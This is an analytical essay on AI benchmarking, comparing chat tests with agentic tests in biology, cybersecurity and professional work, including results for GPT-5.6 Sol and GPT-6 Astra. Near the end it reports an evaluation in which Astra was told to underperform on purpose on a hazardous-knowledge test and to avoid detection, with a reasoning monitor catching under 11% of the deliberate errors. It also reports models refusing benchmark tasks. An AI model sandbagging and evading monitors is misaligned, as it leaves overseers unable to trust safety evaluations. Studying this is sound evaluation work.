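Biology offers a more direct check on whether an agent's work succeeds outside a computer. *ABC-Bench* (Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from SecureBio, has three kinds of task. In the first, the agent designs short pieces of DNA that will join into a longer sequence. In the second, it writes a program that makes a laboratory robot join DNA. The third is a dual-use task, which tests a skill with both protective and harmful applications, and the researchers keep its instructions private.

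Software checks each result against preset criteria, such as whether the robot's program runs and uses the right volumes, and gives partial credit. This resembles a rubric, but no model has to interpret the criteria.

Biologists with a doctorate or equivalent experience spent 175 hours on the same tasks without AI. They had at least two years' experience with the programming language Python and up to five hours per task. Average scores, on a scale from 0 to 1, were:

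| Task | Experts | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Designing DNA pieces | 0.33 | 0.94 | 1.00 | 0.91 |
| Programming the robot | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0.90 | 0.73 |
| Dual-use task | 0.22 | 0.78 | refused | refused |

All the tested models beat the median expert on every task they didn't refuse. Claude's perfect score leaves out refusals, and Claude refused in more than half of the attempts at designing DNA pieces.

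The experts scored low partly because of the format. A biologist would normally design DNA pieces with dedicated software instead of writing a program, and some experts lost points through coding errors. Between 9 and 13 people attempted each task, and they received no feedback between tasks. The comparison shows that agents are better than these biologists at solving biology problems in code, but it is weaker evidence that the agents are better at the biology.

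Liu, Nedungadi and colleagues also ran programs written by o4-mini-high, an OpenAI model from 2025, on a real robot. A human assistant gave the model photographs of the equipment, told it where each material was, and passed on any error messages. Once a program loaded without errors, the robot ran it unchanged. Sequencing confirmed that all three experiments produced the intended DNA.

The model did better here than in simulation, probably because the assistant kept returning error messages until the program worked, whereas the model on its own sometimes submitted work without checking it. Three successes are encouraging but few, since a method that worked only half the time would have a one in eight chance of succeeding three times in a row.

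In the Massachusetts uplift trial, only 15.6% of beginners with AI assembled DNA, and many of the beginners chose the wrong materials. A robot removes the need for steady hands, but the assistant in this experiment also supplied the right materials.

### From GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra

Comparing a new model with its predecessor on both kinds of test can show whether they register the same progress. SecureBio did this before the release of GPT-6 Astra, and OpenAI published the results:

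| Test | What it covers | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | Knowledge | 66.5% | 65.9% |
| WCB | Knowledge | 67.6% | 61.6% |
| Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) | Knowledge | not given | 57.8% |
| ReproBAIT | Reproducing published AI models for biology | 69% | 83% |

Astra's VCT score was the highest SecureBio had recorded. In ReproBAIT, an agent has to rebuild a biological AI model from the paper that describes it, and the score is the rebuilt model's performance as a share of the published model's.

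The evidence for the apparent contrast between knowledge and agentic work has limits. ReproBAIT's result comes from six tasks and a version of Astra trained not to refuse. The knowledge scores come from a different version and leave out refused questions. OpenAI found that Astra refused more often than earlier models on some biology tests, so the two models may have answered different questions. Astra and Sol also scored almost the same on an agentic dual-use task (0.728 and 0.726).

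A wider set of results shows the same unevenness. Most of the following scores come from OpenAI. Artificial Analysis (2026) supplied those for GDP.pdf, in which models answer questions about long professional documents in a single reply:

| Test | What the model does | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| LifeSciBench | Writes an answer | 59.9% | 60.3% |
| HealthBench Professional | Writes an answer | 60.5% | 63.4% |
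| GDP.pdf | Writes an answer from documents | 28.2% | 33.2% |
| BrowseComp | Searches the web | 90.4% | 91.5% |
| DeepSWE | Changes software | 72.7% | 74.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | Works at a command line | 37.3% | 57.9% |
| AutomationBench | Carries out tasks in business software | 18.1% | 41.4% |

The biggest gains are all on agentic tests, so grading only written answers would have missed them. But two agentic tests moved by less than two points, which is less than GDP.pdf and HealthBench Professional did. The table shows launch scores. OpenAI later corrected Astra's HealthBench Professional score to 64.7%, which makes that gain larger.

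Astra's flat scores on LifeSciBench and the pathogen test may be accurate rather than a sign that the tests are failing. OpenAI says it trained Astra specifically for professional settings and computer use, so the model may have gained more skill with tools than knowledge of biology.

### Agentic tests fill up too

OpenAI has retired two agentic cybersecurity tests, an internal set of hacking exercises and CVE-Bench, because recent models have saturated them. It also dropped two older tests of whether hidden instructions can mislead an agent. Astra got full marks on ExploitBench even at the lowest reasoning setting OpenAI tried. OpenAI suspects that familiarity with old software flaws inflated this result, so it built a version from flaws published between June and August 2026. On that version Astra scored 39.0% and Sol 5.5%.

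The same thing happened with general command-line work. Artificial Analysis replaced an older version of Terminal-Bench in its index with version 4.0. In Mercor's results, the top score is 87.3% on version 2.1 and 59.6% on version 4.0. Top scores on some other agentic tests are still much lower. In ProgramBench, for example, agents have to rebuild complete programs such as a database or a video converter, and the best agent rebuilds only 20.0% of them.

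These tests have the same short useful life as chat tests, and designers extend it the same way, by writing harder or newer tasks.

### The argument for moving on

The case for spending less on chat tests has three premises:

1. The best models' scores bunch together.
2. The remaining gaps are mostly noise.
3. Valuable work increasingly consists of carrying out tasks, which a chat answer can't demonstrate.

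If all three hold, researchers should put their money and experts' time into other tests. Cai (2025), who develops tests at SecureBio, makes part of this case for biology in *The State and the Science of AI-Bio Evals*. Cai describes many of the field's tests as "pretty much saturated" and points out that VCT measures only single exchanges. SecureBio's next step was ABC-Bench.

### Do the top scores bunch together?

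Grading chat answers does tell us less on several well-known tests, because the top models now have similar scores. Artificial Analysis removed GPQA Diamond, a set of multiple-choice science questions, from its index in September 2026 because models had saturated it. In Mercor's results, the top five models score between 94.6% and 96.2% on it. Grading with rubrics doesn't prevent top scores from being close together. On AdvancedIF, which uses rubrics to test how well models follow complex instructions, the top five score between 84.0% and 86.7%.

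Agentic scores bunch together as well, though. Mercor publishes a test with single written answers, APEX-1, alongside APEX-Agents. Both cover banking, law and consulting, and APEX-1 adds medicine:

| | APEX-1 | APEX-Agents |
|---|---|---|
| Best score | 81.1% ± 2.0 | 84.2% ± 4.3 |
| Fifth-best score | 75.1% ± 2.2 | 77.6% ± 4.5 |
| Gap | 6.0 points | 6.6 points |
| Margin of error for the gap | 3.0 points | 6.2 points |

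The chat test ranks these models more clearly than the agentic test does. The gap on the chat test is twice its margin, while the gap on the agentic test is barely larger than its margin. The margins in the last row treat the two scores as independent.

New rubrics can also leave plenty of room for improvement. GDP.pdf has 1,275 criteria written by experts, and its best score in September was 33.2%. The test is hard partly because missing one criterion fails the whole task, and because models have to read long documents as well as recall facts. But each task is still one prompt and one written reply. Together with the results on HealthBench Professional, this shows that the first premise is true only of particular chat tests.

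### Are the remaining gaps mostly noise?

OpenAI believes the original HealthBench is approaching a noise ceiling, which supports this premise for that test. On other tests, models can score equally because the format is too easy to show a real difference between them. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, 2025) gives an example from VCT. When OpenAI had its models pick one correct option per question, o1 and its successor o3 both scored 59%. When SecureBio required them to find every correct option, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%.

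Noise is at least as serious a problem for agents. They take many steps, and one mistake can spoil the result, so repeated attempts at the same task often end differently. Long tasks also cost more to write and run, which keeps tests small. Mercor reports a margin of error of 8.1 points for the top agent on a banking test with 97 tasks. On Harvey LAB, a test of legal work, the best score is 27.4%, with a margin of error of 5.4 points. The next four agents score between 22.4% and 23.0%, so they are nearly tied even though most of the test is unsolved.

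So the second premise has some support for older chat tests, but it gives little reason to prefer agentic ones. Designers can reduce the noise in both kinds of test with more tasks, clearer criteria and repeated runs.

### Does the value lie in carrying out the work?

This premise has the strongest support. A chat answer about a spreadsheet can't show whether the finished file would work, and in the uplift trials, good written advice often didn't lead to good laboratory work. The large gains on Terminal-Bench and AutomationBench are also in skills that a knowledge test doesn't measure.

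The most detailed evidence on what execution adds comes from AA-Briefcase, a benchmark described in Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026). Agents work on 91 tasks from business projects that last several weeks, with thousands of files, some contradictory. A rubric covers the facts, and pairwise comparisons cover the quality of the analysis and presentation. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, the leading model, Claude Fable 5, met every criterion on only 3% of the tasks.

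The strongest group of models met about 55% of the criteria that required only the prompt and about 40% of those that required five or more files. Finding and combining files therefore made the work harder, but these models missed nearly half of the criteria even when no files were needed. Weaker models mostly failed by overlooking files or producing unusable documents, while stronger ones more often left out some requirements.

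Written answers also still matter in themselves. More than a billion people use AI, and many of their questions need only a written reply. When a user asks whether their father can take ibuprofen, the model only has to answer, and a wrong answer can do harm. Even in APEX-Agents, most tasks end in a message.

The agentic tests also leave out much valuable work. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded physical work and tasks that require extensive tacit knowledge or communication between people from GDPval, and they gave each model a complete description of the task. Figuring out what the task is can be a large part of a real job. A conversation with a well-designed simulated user may test that better than an agentic task with complete instructions.

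### Where should the effort go?

Chat tests can be worth keeping even if execution matters more than before, because they are cheap. A chat test needs one reply per question, so developers can repeat it for every version of a model. Running AA-Briefcase with Claude Fable 5 cost more than $31 per task, or about $2,800 for all 91 tasks, though the cheapest model cost about four cents per task. Having experts compare finished products, as GDPval does, costs far more.

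Repeating chat tests on new models helps developers find regressions that agentic tests can miss. Astra scored six points lower than Sol on WCB, a chat test, but 14 points higher on ReproBAIT, an agentic one. The drop may reflect which questions Astra refused rather than lost knowledge, but a developer with only the ReproBAIT result would not have known to check.

Chat tests can also still help rule out a dangerous ability when a model scores low, a use that SecureBio stressed. Reed and colleagues describe a score below expert level as a natural threshold for this. OpenAI's open-ended version of ProtocolQA, which asks models to find the mistakes in laboratory procedures, still allows such a comparison. Astra scored 41.4%, or 45.4% if refusals count as correct, which is below OpenAI's threshold of 54%, based on strong experts' results.

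OpenAI still treats Astra as able to give beginners meaningful help with biological threats because it exceeded the thresholds on three other tests. A low score on one skill can't outweigh high scores on others, and it is convincing only if the model was trying. On a test of tacit knowledge, Astra scored 63.3%, but 90.0% if refusals count as correct. OpenAI also told Astra to do badly on purpose on WMDP, a test of hazardous knowledge, and its accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told it to avoid detection, a monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors. Astra was following instructions, so this isn't evidence that it hides its abilities unprompted, but it weakens any safety claim that depends on one low score.

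Reed and colleagues found a related gap in the reports on three leading models from 2025. None of the reports specified which results would have disproved its conclusions, so a company can describe a low score as reassuring and a high one as inconclusive.

The skill of writing rubrics also carries over to agents. *Is Bash All You Need?* (2026), which compares the tools available to agents, uses a grader that checks each APEX-Agents criterion against both the final reply and the changed files. In Artificial Analysis' version of Harvey LAB, three model graders apply the rubric to a finished legal document, and the grading also compares the document with its sources. A document that meets every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a serious fabrication.

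That rule would improve many chat tests, where an invented fact often costs nothing unless someone wrote a criterion against it.

The three premises therefore justify retiring particular tests and putting more new effort into agentic tests, but not abandoning graded chat answers. Running existing chat tests costs little compared with having experts write new tasks, so the harder choice for a developer with a limited budget is what those experts should write next. Tasks in two versions, one asking for a written answer and one asking an agent to do the work, would be especially useful because the difference between the scores would measure how much difficulty execution adds.
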